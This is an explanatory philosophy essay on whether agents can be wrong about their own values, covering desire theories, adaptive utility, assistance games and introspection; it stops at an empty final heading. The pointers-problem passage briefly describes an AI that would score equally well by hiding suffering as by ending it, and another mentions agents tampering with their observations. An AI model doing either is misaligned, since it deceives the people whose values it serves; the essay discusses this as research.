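# Can an Agent Be Ignorant of Its Own True Values, and What Would Make Values True?

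## What are an agent's values, and what could "true" add?

People often say that they were wrong about what they wanted. A woman might train for a profession, enter it and conclude that she never wanted it. People who say this assume that they can have false beliefs about what they want, as they can about their blood pressure. Whether they are right matters to several fields. Philosophers of mind ask what a desire is and how people know their own. Moral philosophers ask whether what a person wants can differ from what she ought to want. Economists who judge policies by people's preferences have to decide which preferences count. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, face the question when they try to say which human values a machine should serve.

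### Agents, desires and preferences

An agent is anything that chooses among options based on what it believes and what it wants, such as a woman deciding between two flats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) allows that groups can have preferences too, so a housing cooperative voting on a new lift may also be an agent.

An agent's values are the things it cares about for their own sake and lets guide its choices. A father may want his daughter to be well partly because he sleeps badly when she is ill. He values her welfare if he would still care about it no matter how well he slept.

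Desire is a wider notion. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself some, she enjoys the thought of it, her mind keeps returning to it, and it seems to her a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies makes her state a desire. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On pleasure-based theories, it is to be disposed to feel pleased when the thing seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be. On good-based theories, it is for the thing to seem good to one, or to believe that it is good. Nora may want tea for itself, or she may want it only to stay awake, which would make her desire instrumental. A person can also have a desire without thinking about it. A man may want new skates for three months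 but think of them only twice. He is not ignorant of the desire in between, since he would report it at once if asked.

A preference compares two things. A stated preference is what an agent says it wants, as when a commuter tells a pollster that he would rather cycle to work than drive. His revealed preference is what his choices suggest, given assumptions about his beliefs and his rationality. If he drives every morning, his choices suggest that he prefers driving. The assumptions matter. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept that a ten-year-old who chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla prefers chocolate. But they don't infer a preference in the same way when a worker puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares, because workers in surveys rate those shares, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. Her choice may reflect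 a taste for risk or a mistaken belief about how risky the shares are.

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. With choices under risk, the numbers can also represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, imagines a Mr X who pays $5 for a ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. If Mr X weighs each result by its probability, the purchase makes sense only when

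(1/1,000) × (utility of winning) ≥ (disutility of losing $5),

so winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as the loss, although the prize is only 200 times the stake. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car. None of this requires a list of numbers in Mr X's head. The function is an observer's summary of his preferences, and some preferences admit no such summary. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function over the three, because no numbers satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

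### Two meanings of "true"

An agent's "true values" can mean the values it actually has, whatever it believes about them. The phrase can also mean its correct values, the ones it ought to have by some standard, such as morality, the agent's own good or the honour of its family.

An example in Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* shows the difference between what an agent values and what he ought to value. Henry James's character Owen Wingrave hates everything about military life, but his relatives insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. They mean that he ought to care about this, so his hatred of the army doesn't refute them, though it would if they were describing his actual values. The dispute is then about whether any such standard binds him. Williams thinks it very plausible that no claim of this sort is true, because he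 holds that an agent's reasons must be reachable by deliberation from motives the agent already has. Even if he is right about the family, we can still ask what Owen actually values.

In ordinary speech, people switch between the senses without noticing. Williams describes a man who needs medicine but denies, persuasively and consistently, that he has any interest in his health. Other people still say he has a reason to take it. They may suspect that at some level he wants to be well, which is a guess about his actual values and could be wrong. If they drop that suspicion but still say he has a reason, they are using the same words to make a claim about correct values.

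Economists face the same ambiguity. Beshears and colleagues define normative preferences as those that represent a person's "true interests", but they also write of choices that fail to reveal "a true preference". The interests of the worker with the employer's shares (what would be good for her) may coincide with her preferences (what she wants), but that needs an argument. Laibson (2010) shows why this matters. In a typical American firm, about 40% of employees have joined the pension plan after a year if they must sign up unprompted, 50% if they need only tick a box, 70% if the firm asks them to make a choice, and 90% if it enrols everyone who does not opt out. He calls all four figures positive preferences, meaning descriptions of what people do, and asks which is the normative one. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, blames a long deadlock in welfare economics on a failure to notice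 that "preference" has two senses.

A person's moral views are not automatically her correct values. Harsanyi says each person has personal preferences, which guide her everyday behaviour and favour her family and friends, and moral preferences, which guide her thinking in the possibly rare moments when she forces herself to be impartial. She really has both kinds of preference, but it is a further claim that she ought to live by the moral ones.

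### Four mistakes that Ana might have made

In an invented case, Ana has worked for ten years to become a surgeon, and has said throughout that she wants to be one. When she fails the final exam, she feels relieved.

Her friends might conclude that she never really wanted to be a surgeon. That could refer to any of at least four different mistakes, and each would imply something different about her.

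Ana may have a wrong belief about the means to what she wants. Williams's example is a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle that contains petrol. He knows what he wants but is wrong about what is in the bottle. Suppose that Ana has always wanted to look after sick people for many years, and took up surgery because she believed that surgeons do this. Then she has known her values all along and was wrong about what surgeons do. But if she still believed that surgery would give her what she wanted, failing should have upset her. To explain her relief, we must add that she had begun to doubt this, perhaps after months of meeting her patients mainly under anaesthetic.

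Ana may instead have a wrong belief about what she wants. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. She would reject the feeling if she saw where it came from. Ana might similarly want her father's admiration and have mistaken that desire for a love of surgery. Learning more about hospitals would not correct her mistake. On this account, her relief is a sign of something that was already true, and what she said over ten years was sincere but false.

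A hidden motive is not always a hidden value, though. Williams allows that an agent may be ignorant of part of his own motivation, but adds that an unconscious wish may be related to an action only symbolically. If Ana misread an exam question out of an unconscious wish to punish her father, the wish would help to explain why she failed, but it would not follow that failing was a sensible way to get anything she cares about.

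On another account, Ana knows each of her values but has not seen what they imply. She cares about difficult manual work and about being at home in the evenings while her children are small. She would admit to both but has never considered them together. In Carlsmith's moral example, Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. He also thinks that no morally relevant difference separates the cases. He is aware of each opinion and has overlooked only that they conflict. Ana's relief might come from half-seeing a similar conflict. Reflection could then help her without uncovering any new fact about surgery or any buried motive. It might not settle everything, because once Giovanni sees the inconsistency, he still has to decide which opinion to give up.

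The remaining possibility is that Ana values the wrong thing. Suppose she wants a comfortable and admired life, knows that she wants it, correctly judges that surgery would be less comfortable than she had hoped, and is relieved to be out of it. Someone may still object that a person with her gifts ought to care more about the patients she could have saved. This is the Wingrave family's kind of complaint. Her relief isn't evidence for or against it, because her feelings show at most what she cares about, not what she should care about.

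Only on the second account, where Ana has a wrong belief about what she wants, is she ignorant of her actual values in the plain sense. Yet in all four she might say afterwards, "I thought I wanted to be a surgeon, and I was wrong." Which account fits depends largely on whether she wanted surgery for its own sake or as a means to something else, and her ten years of effort would look the same either way. Mistakes about means are also so familiar that they can make the other accounts seem more certain than they are. Carlsmith lists eight cases in which people seem to err about what to value and finds that basically only one fits the simple pattern of not knowing what one's actions bring about. In that case, a man is devoted to a "puppy" that is really a robot without consciousness.

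Ana may also have made no mistake. Many people feel relief when a long strain ends, even if they wanted what they were working toward. Or she may have wanted to be a surgeon at twenty and stopped wanting it by thirty, in which case her old statements were true when she made them.

### An agent with a slot for its goal, and one without

These accounts are easy to tell apart in the example because it stipulates what Ana values in each. Carlsmith imagines an agent whose values nobody would need to stipulate. Clippy is a robot that maximizes paperclips because its programmers wrote that goal into a "utility function slot" in its architecture. Its behaviour is therefore evidence of its values, and an engineer could check that evidence by reading the slot.

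For such an agent, ignorance of its own values is simple to define. Let *U* be the utility function in the slot, and let *B* be the function that Clippy believes is there. Clippy is wrong about its own values if, for some outcomes *x* and *y*, *U* ranks *x* above *y* and *B* does not. It is uncertain about its values if it has no settled belief about *U*. This definition separates ignorance of values from other mistakes. Even if *B* matches *U* exactly, Clippy could mistake a box of staples for paperclips, or fail to work out that melting down its tools today will mean fewer clips next year. And someone who thinks that paperclips do not matter can say that *U* itself is the wrong function to have.

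The slot's contents count as Clippy's values because the rest of the machine uses them to plan. If the programmers had connected the robot's planning to a different file containing the word "staples", the robot would be a staple maximizer, even with the word "paperclips" still in the slot.

Carlsmith assumes that human beings have nothing like *U*, though he grants that this may be disputed. He describes a person's beliefs, values and habits of thought as "a jumbled, interconnected mess". Without *U*, we need something else against which to check what Ana believes about herself, and the candidates disagree. On the action-based theory, her ten years of study are strong evidence that she wants to be a surgeon, or wants something she expected surgery to bring. A pleasure-based theory gives weight to her relief, since a person who wants to pass should be unhappy to learn that she has failed.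 If desiring something is believing it good, then Ana desires to become a surgeon as long as she sincerely believes that would be good, even if she is relieved to have failed. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers distinguishes desires that consist in feeling from goal states, and says that many philosophers confuse the two. If he is right, Ana might have surgery as a goal but lack the feeling, and whether she wants it would depend on which of the two we mean.

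Even within one theory, a single episode shows little about how much someone cares, because the strength of a feeling is an uneven guide to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire points out that the same concern for a child moves a person more when she is wide awake than when she is sleepy, and that a dog bite may distress her more than chickenpox even if she thinks the harm is about the same.

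Without a slot, it is also harder to tell discovering a value from changing one. Suppose Ana spends a year teaching biology and comes to love it. With Clippy, an engineer could compare the slot before and after to see whether the robot had learned what its goal was or acquired a new one, but nobody can make that comparison for Ana. Some philosophers would instead identify her values with whatever she would want after ideal reflection, but they would then have to say which kinds of reflection reveal her values and which replace them.

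Ana may still have actual values that she is ignorant of. English speakers follow grammar rules that they misstate when asked, and those rules need not be stored in one place in the brain. A person's values could be spread through her in the same way. But competent speakers judge some sentences inconsistently, and Ana's ambition may be a similarly unclear case.

Three questions remain about Ana, and about any agent without a slot. The first is whether there is a fact about what she values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences distinguishes two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. Some gaps can be filled in exactly one way, so observation or introspection may be able to find the answer. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Ana's uncertainty between surgery and teaching could be either kind, and the two might feel the same to her.

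If there is a fact about what she truly values, how could she or anyone else find it? Her choices, statements and relief suggest different values. What we can infer from her choices depends on what she believed when she made them, and asking her again may lead her to make up her mind on the spot.

If Ana never wanted to be a surgeon, she should turn down a second attempt at the exam even after a month's rest, whereas if she was merely exhausted, she should take it. Correct predictions might still not settle what makes a claim about her values true. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagines a computer-generated object, a "squirgle", on a television screen. Viewers can predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and can discover a scratch they had missed, although no squirgle exists behind the picture.

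## Can a rational agent be uncertain about its own utility function?

The question looks confused in the standard theory of rational choice, which derives an agent's utility function from her preferences. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences among options with uncertain outcomes obey certain axioms, she chooses as if she assigned a probability to each state of the world and a utility to each outcome, then took the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability as in Mr X's lottery. The axioms require, among other things, that she can compare any two options and that her preferences never run in a circle, as the stamp collector's do. Preferences that satisfy the axioms determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are as arbitrary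 as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

On this view, surgery gets a higher number than teaching because Ana prefers surgery. There is no further fact about utility behind her preference that she could be ignorant of. If she starts choosing teaching, the theorist writes down a different function.

The theorem doesn't show that people know their own preferences. A shopper's choices might obey every axiom even if she predicts them badly. But in the theory, her ignorance has no bearing on how she should choose. Houlding points out in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) that the theory assumes an agent knows her true preferences, can answer hypothetical questions about them, and gets exactly the utility she expected from each outcome. An agent like that would have little reason to accept a free sample of a food whose ingredients she already knew.

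### Treating one's own utility as an unknown

In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a theory they called adaptive utility, in which an agent is uncertain about her utility function and learns about it from experience. In Houlding's version, the agent has a "state of mind" θ, which determines what she really prefers. She does not know θ and cannot choose it, any more than someone who has never eaten a banana can decide whether she will like it better than an apple. She gives each possible θ a probability and values an option *d* at

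(adaptive utility of *d*) = sum over θ of P(θ) × u(*d* | θ),

where u(*d* | θ) is the utility *d* would have for her if θ were her state of mind. Her true preferences stay fixed while her beliefs about them change.

Suppose that Ana, before she starts her training, thinks that one of two utility functions is hers.

| | Probability | Surgery | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.6 | 10 | 4 |
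| Second function | 0.4 | 0 | 6 |

If she has to choose now, surgery is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and teaching is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.8. She picks surgery, and there is a 40% chance that she has picked the career she likes less.

Now suppose that she can first spend some months working in a hospital, where she will learn for certain which function is hers. She has a 0.6 probability of learning that it is the first and choosing surgery, worth 10, and a 0.4 probability of learning that it is the second and choosing teaching, worth 6. Her expectation rises from 6 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, so the trial is worth 2.4, and she should accept it if spending those months there lowers her utility by less than that.

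A less reliable trial is worth less. If it indicates the right function only 80% of the time, her expectation is 7.2 and the trial is worth 1.2. If it is right 60% of the time or less, it is worth nothing, because even a discouraging result would leave surgery at least as good a bet as teaching.

If Ana cannot learn anything before she chooses, her uncertainty makes no difference to what she does. Bea knows that her utilities are 6 for surgery and 4.8 for teaching, and she chooses surgery, as Ana does. They also value any lottery between the two careers identically, since a chance *s* of surgery and otherwise teaching is worth 6*s* + 4.8(1 − *s*) to each of them. An observer could tell them apart only by offering the trial. Ana would give up as much as 2.4 units of utility for it, and Bea would give up none. Houlding finds that adaptive utility differs from the standard theory only when an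 agent makes a series of decisions and can learn between them. It can then be rational to start with an option that looks worse, if trying it would be informative. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) describes this kind of exploration as an investment in information.

Some evidence suggests that people explore in this way. Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane of three years of detergent purchases by 3,000 households in the United States. A model in which shoppers sometimes try an unfamiliar brand to learn about it fitted the purchases slightly better than one in which they always buy whatever looks best at the time. But the shoppers may have been learning how well each detergent removed stains, rather than learning about their own preferences.

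A defender of the standard theory could say something similar about Ana. We could describe the outcomes more fully, as "being a surgeon and finding it absorbing" and "being a surgeon and finding it dreary". Ana knows which of these she prefers. She doesn't know how she would react to the work, but the standard theory can treat that fact about her psychology as it treats any other uncertain fact, such as tomorrow's weather. The expected utilities are the same under both descriptions, so we can't use them to decide which description is right. Ana is uncertain about her values only if she may want surgery for its own sake, and not just as a means to absorbing work.

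A change of mind can be a change in preferences rather than a discovery about them, and adaptive utility also makes it easy to mistake the first for the second. In one of Cyert and DeGroot's examples, as Houlding reports it, a homeowner receives an offer at her asking price and then no longer wants to sell at that price. Houlding doubts that such cases involve learning about one's preferences. He also thinks that fashions are more likely to come from changes in what people like than from changes in their beliefs about what they like. He seems right. The theory assumes that θ stays fixed, so a reversal supports it only if we have some other reason to think that the person's taste stayed the same.

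### Keeping options open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, approached uncertain tastes from the other direction. He started with choices and asked when they would look like the choices of someone unsure of her tastes. The choices are between menus, sets of options from which a person will later pick one. Ahn and Sarver (2021) give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak. If she were sure that she would want steak, a menu with only steak would be as good as a menu with both. If she strictly prefers the menu with both to either dish alone, she is choosing as if she were uncertain about her future taste. In the simplest version, the value of a menu *M* is

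V(*M*) = sum over tastes *s* of P(*s*) × (utility under *s* of the best option in *M*).

Ana's numbers fit this formula. A menu containing only surgery is worth 6 to her, and one containing only teaching is worth 4.8. A menu with both is worth 8.4 if she learns her taste before she picks.

Kreps's result concerns future tastes, and a diner who doesn't know what she will want tonight may still know everything she values now. Kreps also claims only that a person who prefers larger menus can be described "as if" she were uncertain. She might keep her options open out of habit, or because she dislikes being told what to do.

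Ahn and Sarver add the choice the person later makes from the menu. Their main result covers an agent who correctly anticipates her future choices, but they also work out when her behaviour shows that she completely overlooked some of her later tastes. Suppose Ana at twenty would give up nothing to keep the option of teaching, but at thirty she chooses to teach. At twenty she gave no weight to a taste she later acted on. This is closer to what people mean when they say they did not know themselves, although her taste may have changed in a way nobody could have foreseen.

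### The unit of measurement

The calculation for Ana assumes that her two utility functions use the same unit. If we multiply the second function by ten, surgery is still worth 0 and teaching is worth 60. On its own, the new function ranks the two careers, and every gamble between them, in the same order as before, because the theorem doesn't fix the unit. But the expected value of teaching is now 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 60 = 26.4, against 6 for surgery, so Ana should teach. Any multiplier above 1.5 reverses her decision. Changing the zero point doesn't affect it. If we add 100 to both numbers in the second function, both careers gain 40 in expected value and surgery stays ahead.

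Before Ana can average her two utility functions, someone has to specify how a unit of one compares with a unit of the other. Economists face the same problem when they try to add up different people's utilities.

Ana's choices between menus will not settle it. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard models of this kind cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. The formula for V(*M*) multiplies each utility by a probability, so only the product affects her choices. A woman who gives each function a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 12 and 4.8 under the first and 0 and 4.8 under the second, would value every menu of careers exactly as Ana does.

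Richer data can help. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, let menus contain lotteries and so obtained uniqueness results that Kreps could not. Sadowski lets choices between menus depend on observable circumstances to identify a person's beliefs. Ahn and Sarver show that a person's choices between menus, combined with her choices from them, fix both her probabilities and the relative size of her utilities. If she turns out to want steak on 60% of evenings and foresaw this, her probability for that taste is 0.6, and the relative size of her utilities follows from what she would give up to keep steak on the menu. The method works better for dinners than for careers, because Ana will not choose a career often enough for anyone to measure how frequently she picks each one.

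Another approach, proposed by Boutilier and discussed by Houlding, makes the functions comparable by assuming that they share the same best outcome and the same worst outcome. We can then score the best outcome 1 and the worst 0 in both functions. Houlding objects that this assumption is unreasonable for many decisions. When Ana chooses between surgery and teaching, her best outcome under one function is her worst under the other. More may also be at stake under one state of mind than under another. In Houlding's own example, a patient is unsure how much a quick recovery matters to her. The best result of treatment has a utility of 1 if speed matters most to her, but only 0.7 if she considers it fairly important.

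Houlding instead asks the agent to compare pairs, each made up of an outcome and a state of mind. Ana would compare being a teacher who prefers teaching with a gamble. If she wins, she is a surgeon who prefers surgery. If she loses, she is a surgeon who would rather have taught. If she finds the two options equally good when the chance of winning is 60%, her original numbers are right. With the second function multiplied by ten, she would be just as happy to be a surgeon who prefers surgery as to take a gamble that gives her a one-in-six chance of being a teacher who prefers teaching and otherwise makes her a surgeon who would rather have taught. The two sets of numbers therefore describe different people, provided that Ana has an answer to such questions.

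It isn't obvious that she does. Nobody can offer her these gambles, because she can't choose what kind of person she is. Houlding admits that the task is "far from trivial". Houlding also admits that if an agent built her utilities this way, the theory would lose much of its motivation, since it would again assume that she knew her preferences outright. She would know how she ranks every combination of a career and a taste, and be uncertain only about which taste she has. An agent who cannot make the comparisons could drop the axiom that requires her to compare everything, but then the theory may no longer determine which career she should choose.

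A rational agent can therefore be uncertain about its own utility function without contradiction. The models allow this by stipulating that one of the candidate functions is true, but they cannot show that anything in Ana makes one of those functions true.

### Helping someone who is still learning what she likes

This uncertainty also affects anyone who tries to help the agent. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that assists a person who is still finding out what she wants. In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, a player chooses which of several arms to pull and tries to collect as much as she can. Each arm pays out at random, with its own unknown average.

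Imagine that the arms are lunches and the payoff is how much a woman enjoys them. Each day goes as follows.

1. She asks for a dish, based on every meal she has had and how much she liked it.
2. The robot hears her request and orders a dish, which may be a different one.
3. She eats it and finds out how much she likes it.

The robot knows what she asked for and what she ate, but never learns directly whether she enjoyed it. Chan and colleagues measure the pair's failure by its regret, the total enjoyment lost by not having had the best dish every day:

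regret = sum over days of (average payoff of the best dish − average payoff of the dish eaten).

If she already knew what she liked and only made occasional slips, the robot could order whatever she requested most often, and the expected regret would stay finite however long they went on. The same rule can fail badly when she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she knows her usual sandwich well and would love the noodles, but her first bowl is a bad one. If she always asks for the dish with the best average so far, she goes back to the sandwich. The robot takes her repeated requests as proof that she prefers it and orders it every day. She never gets a second bowl, so neither of them discovers the mistake. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can keep losing a fixed amount per day, on average, forever.

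A better robot can prevent this if the woman most often asks for the dish that has been best in her experience so far, which is a fairly weak condition. The robot keeps ordering every dish, but on a shrinking share of days. On the other days, it orders the dish she has requested most often. Her impression of each dish approaches the truth, and the average daily regret falls to zero.

For the robot to pick the wrong dish with probability at most *f* when there are *N* dishes, her requests must also contain at least (1 − *f*) × log₂*N* − 1 bits of information about which dish is best. With four dishes and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits.

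A person who learns well alone may do worse with a robot's help than a poor learner with the same help. Suppose a woman asks for yesterday's lunch again if she liked it, and for something else at random if she didn't. Alone, she never settles on a dish, because even the best one sometimes disappoints her and she abandons it. But the robot can infer from each request whether she liked her last meal, at least when meals are simply good or bad, so it can keep a full record of her experience and apply the best possible learning strategy to it. A more sensible woman averages over all her past meals. After thirty bowls of noodles, one bad bowl hardly changes her average, so she asks for noodles again and the robot can't tell that she disliked the last bowl.

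Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people choosing among four arms for 50 rounds. With help from a trained robot, the crude strategy earned 3.75 more payoffs on average, and its regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. That best strategy earned 0.71 fewer payoffs when assisted. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to imperfect training, since the robot could have avoided it by copying every request, so the loss is weak evidence that robots hold good learners back. A comparison across a dozen strategies is a better test. Strategies whose choices carried more information about the best arm had lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82).

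A robot that assumed people already knew what they wanted and erred only at random left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than with no help. For three of the five, an observer that made the same assumption had a worse estimate of the true payoffs after watching five choices than if it had seen none. Assuming the wrong learning strategy could also do harm, although a robot trained to help one simple kind of learner improved the results of all the other imperfect ones. An engineer can't infer the right strategy from a person's choices alone, since many combinations of goals and habits produce the same behaviour.

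All of these people were simulated, and Chan and colleagues say that their strategies are too simple to represent real human behaviour. The crude strategy is also much less appealing when the robot hears only about dishes that she eats, because she then has to use up a meal to send a signal. The model also assumes that each option has a fixed average value for the person and that what she feels afterwards is a fair sample of that value. Both assumptions are in dispute in Ana's case.

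Researchers still commonly assume that the human knows what she wants. The bandit model belongs to a family called assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a goal that the machine has to infer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the builder sees the target house. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explicitly states that the human knows the objective, and she picks actions to teach it to the robot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the person's preferences change from round to round, but she observes them each time before she acts.

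The assumption is harmless when the task is to copy a plan the user has in front of her. It would be risky in an assistant that advised Ana at twenty, because she could not teach it a preference she had not discovered, and it might take her determined efforts to become a surgeon as clear evidence of her goal.

### Knowing the rule but not the answer

In the models so far, an agent overcomes her ignorance by trying things. But she may also know exactly what she cares about and still not know which option she prefers. Suppose a family of five wants the flat that minimises their total weekly travelling time, counting each person's longest day twice. They know the rule and have the timetables, but until somebody does the sums, they don't know which of two flats is better by their own standard.

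Clippy could be in the same position. An engineer might fill its utility slot with a short program that takes a week to run on a single outcome. Clippy could read every line of the program and still not know which of two outcomes has the higher utility.

Standard decision theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes an agent's probabilities respect logic and arithmetic, so she is already certain of anything that follows from what she knows. Real agents have limited time, and it makes sense for them to treat a calculation much as Ana treats her months in the hospital. If the family thinks the calculation has a fair chance of changing their minds, it is worth spending an evening on it. The unit problem need not arise here, because they have only one utility function and are uncertain about its output.

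The rule and the timetables together determine the answer, so there is also a fact for the family to find, even if nobody ever works it out. People's values may not be like this. Ana has no formula for weighing hard manual work against evenings at home, and when she thinks about the two together she may be making up the weights as she goes.

### Valuing something whose real counterpart is unclear

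People care about many things that they never observe directly. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defines a person's values as a function that assigns a number to each outcome she cares about, where an outcome is a set of complete possible worlds. For example, the outcome "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" includes every world where that is true, however much those worlds differ otherwise. Nobody can inspect a complete world before ranking it, so people rank descriptions and pictures and fill in the rest from their own model of how things are.

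In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth says that his values depend on latent variables, which are things that his model of the world contains but that he has to infer. Suppose that an AI system tries to learn what he wants by showing him pictures of possible worlds. In one of them, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world equal to one that has no genocide, although he would much prefer the second. He cares about what is really happening to the people in that country, but his ranking reflects only his estimate of it from the pictures. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* explains that a system that relied on such rankings would optimize people's estimates of their values, so it would do equally well by ending suffering or by hiding it.

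So far this is ignorance about the world. Wentworth knows that he is against genocide but doesn't know that one is happening. The case becomes harder when the thing someone cares about has no clear match in reality. Carlsmith's man with the robot puppy was devoted to a conscious animal that did not exist, but he could say what was missing. Suppose a botanist has spent her life protecting a rare species of orchid, and genetic tests then show that the plants belong to two species and a large number of hybrids. Perhaps she should now protect both species and remove the hybrids, or protect every plant that looks the way the orchid always looked. Everything she has said and done fits both policies, because she never had to choose between them.

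de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the same problem for artificial agents. An agent's ontology is the set of things that its model of the world contains, and its designers may define its goal in terms of those things. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, the original goal may no longer be well defined, and the agent can't plan until something resolves this. De Blanc argues that such agents need a definite procedure for carrying a goal from an old model into a new one.

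Designers can't always avoid the problem by waiting for the right model. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an agent's utility over a model of its surroundings that it has to learn, partly to keep it from deceiving itself by tampering with its observations. The designers would write specifications in advance, and the agent would look for objects in its model that match them. But if two kinds of object match equally well, as with the orchids, the agent can't tell from the specification alone which of them it was meant to value.

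The botanist's uncertainty may feel like Ana's, but neither a trial period nor a calculation would help the botanist. She already knows all the relevant facts about the plants. Unless something in her old concern for the orchid already favoured one policy, she has no hidden preference to find and will have to decide what to care about from now on.

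## How do people find out what they value, and does asking change the answer?

The botanist knows all the facts about her plants and still has to decide. But most people who wonder what they want feel that there is already an answer and that they are having trouble finding it. Philosophers disagree about how people find it and how they could go wrong, and some of their accounts imply that asking the question helps produce the answer.

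Hardly any philosophers now think that people are always right about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother. Her therapist mistakenly tells her that she distrusts her mother, and she believes him. Kate got this false belief from someone else, and it is harder to say whether she could make such a mistake using the methods that only she can use to learn about her own mind.

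### Looking inward

John Locke thought that people perceive the workings of their own minds by something very like a sense. Modern versions of this inner sense account describe a mechanism. In a passage included in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich picture the mind keeping its beliefs in a "Belief Box". A monitoring mechanism copies a belief from the box, adds "I believe that" to the front and puts the result back. They suggest that a person could learn of her own desires through the same mechanism or a parallel one.

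This account leaves plenty of room for error because a desire is separate from the report of it. The monitoring mechanism could miss a desire or report one that isn't there. Ana could have wanted her father's admiration for ten years without the mechanism detecting it.

The account is most plausible for an agent like Clippy. An engineer could give the robot a routine that reads its utility slot and reports the contents, though the routine might have a bug. It is less clear what such a mechanism would read in a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-knowledge describes as standard the view that a desire, such as Nora's for tea, is at least partly a set of tendencies to act and feel in certain ways. Nobody can observe such tendencies in a single moment of introspection. Ana might notice a warm feeling about surgery, but whether the feeling is part of a desire depends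 on what else it would lead her to do.

The philosopher Alex Byrne, in *Knowing What I Want*, adds that if people had a separate scanner for their own minds, we should expect it to fail in some of them while their reasoning stayed intact. Such a person would notice herself scratching her shin and conclude that she probably had an itch there, but nobody seems to be like this.

### Asking what is desirable

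In 1982 Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks you whether you think there will be a third world war, you answer by thinking about world affairs, not about your own mind. Philosophers call this method transparency, because you look through your belief to what it is about.

Byrne extends the method to desires. A friend asks him whether he wants to eat at a sushi bar across town or at an Indian restaurant across the street. He compares the food, the décor and the bother of the journey, and then says which he wants. At first he tries the rule that if something is your best option, you should believe that you want to do it. But he might want both meals, and only one can be best. He might also judge it best to have dinner with a tedious companion who would take offence at a refusal, and not want to go at all. He therefore changes the rule:

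If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

"Desirable" here means having qualities such as being pleasant or delicious. If it meant "desired", a person would have to know what she wanted before she could use the rule to find out.

The rule has exceptions. Byrne imagines lying miserably on a sofa, knowing that a bike ride by the river would be enjoyable and cheer him up, but not wanting to go. He doesn't wrongly conclude that he wants to go, because he can see that he intends to stay on the sofa, that there is no good reason to stay there, and that his bike is nearby. If he wanted to ride it, he would. But people generally want what they judge desirable, so he thinks the rule is usually reliable.

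What people say they want is most reliable for small things. When an office worker called Jim says that he wants a cup of tea, Byrne thinks we have good reason to believe him, because he will drink it and be visibly satisfied. It would be normal to question whether Jim really wants to be chief executive, or to stay single forever. One reason may be that his colleagues can't test those claims by giving him what he says he wants.

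*Knowing Our Desires* argues that judgements of value are a poorer guide to what we want than Byrne thinks. A man may believe that flossing is desirable because his dentist told him so, yet have no wish to floss. He can see that burning the family photographs would keep him warm on a cold night, yet know that he doesn't want to burn them. He may want another glass of wine while judging it a bad idea. The paper suggests that people tell what they want by how desirable a thing looks to them, not by whether they judge it desirable. The wine can look good to him even though he judges it a bad idea, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

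According to the paper, even this is not fully satisfactory. A person can like something without feeling motivated to get it, and she has to pay some attention to herself to find out whether she feels drawn to it. Evidence from children supports this. If children learned what they want from how desirable the things themselves seemed, they should often assume that everyone wants the same things. But at about two and a half they already recognise that different people want different things, whereas they often attribute their own beliefs to others until after the age of three.

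These objections suggest how Ana could have gone wrong using a method that normally works. At twenty, she asked herself whether being a surgeon was desirable. Her father and teachers had told her it was, and she believed them. Following Byrne's rule, she concluded that she wanted to be one. She may have been right that it was desirable, but her mistake would have been to treat an opinion she had taken from other people as a sign of her own desire.

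### Katherine's question

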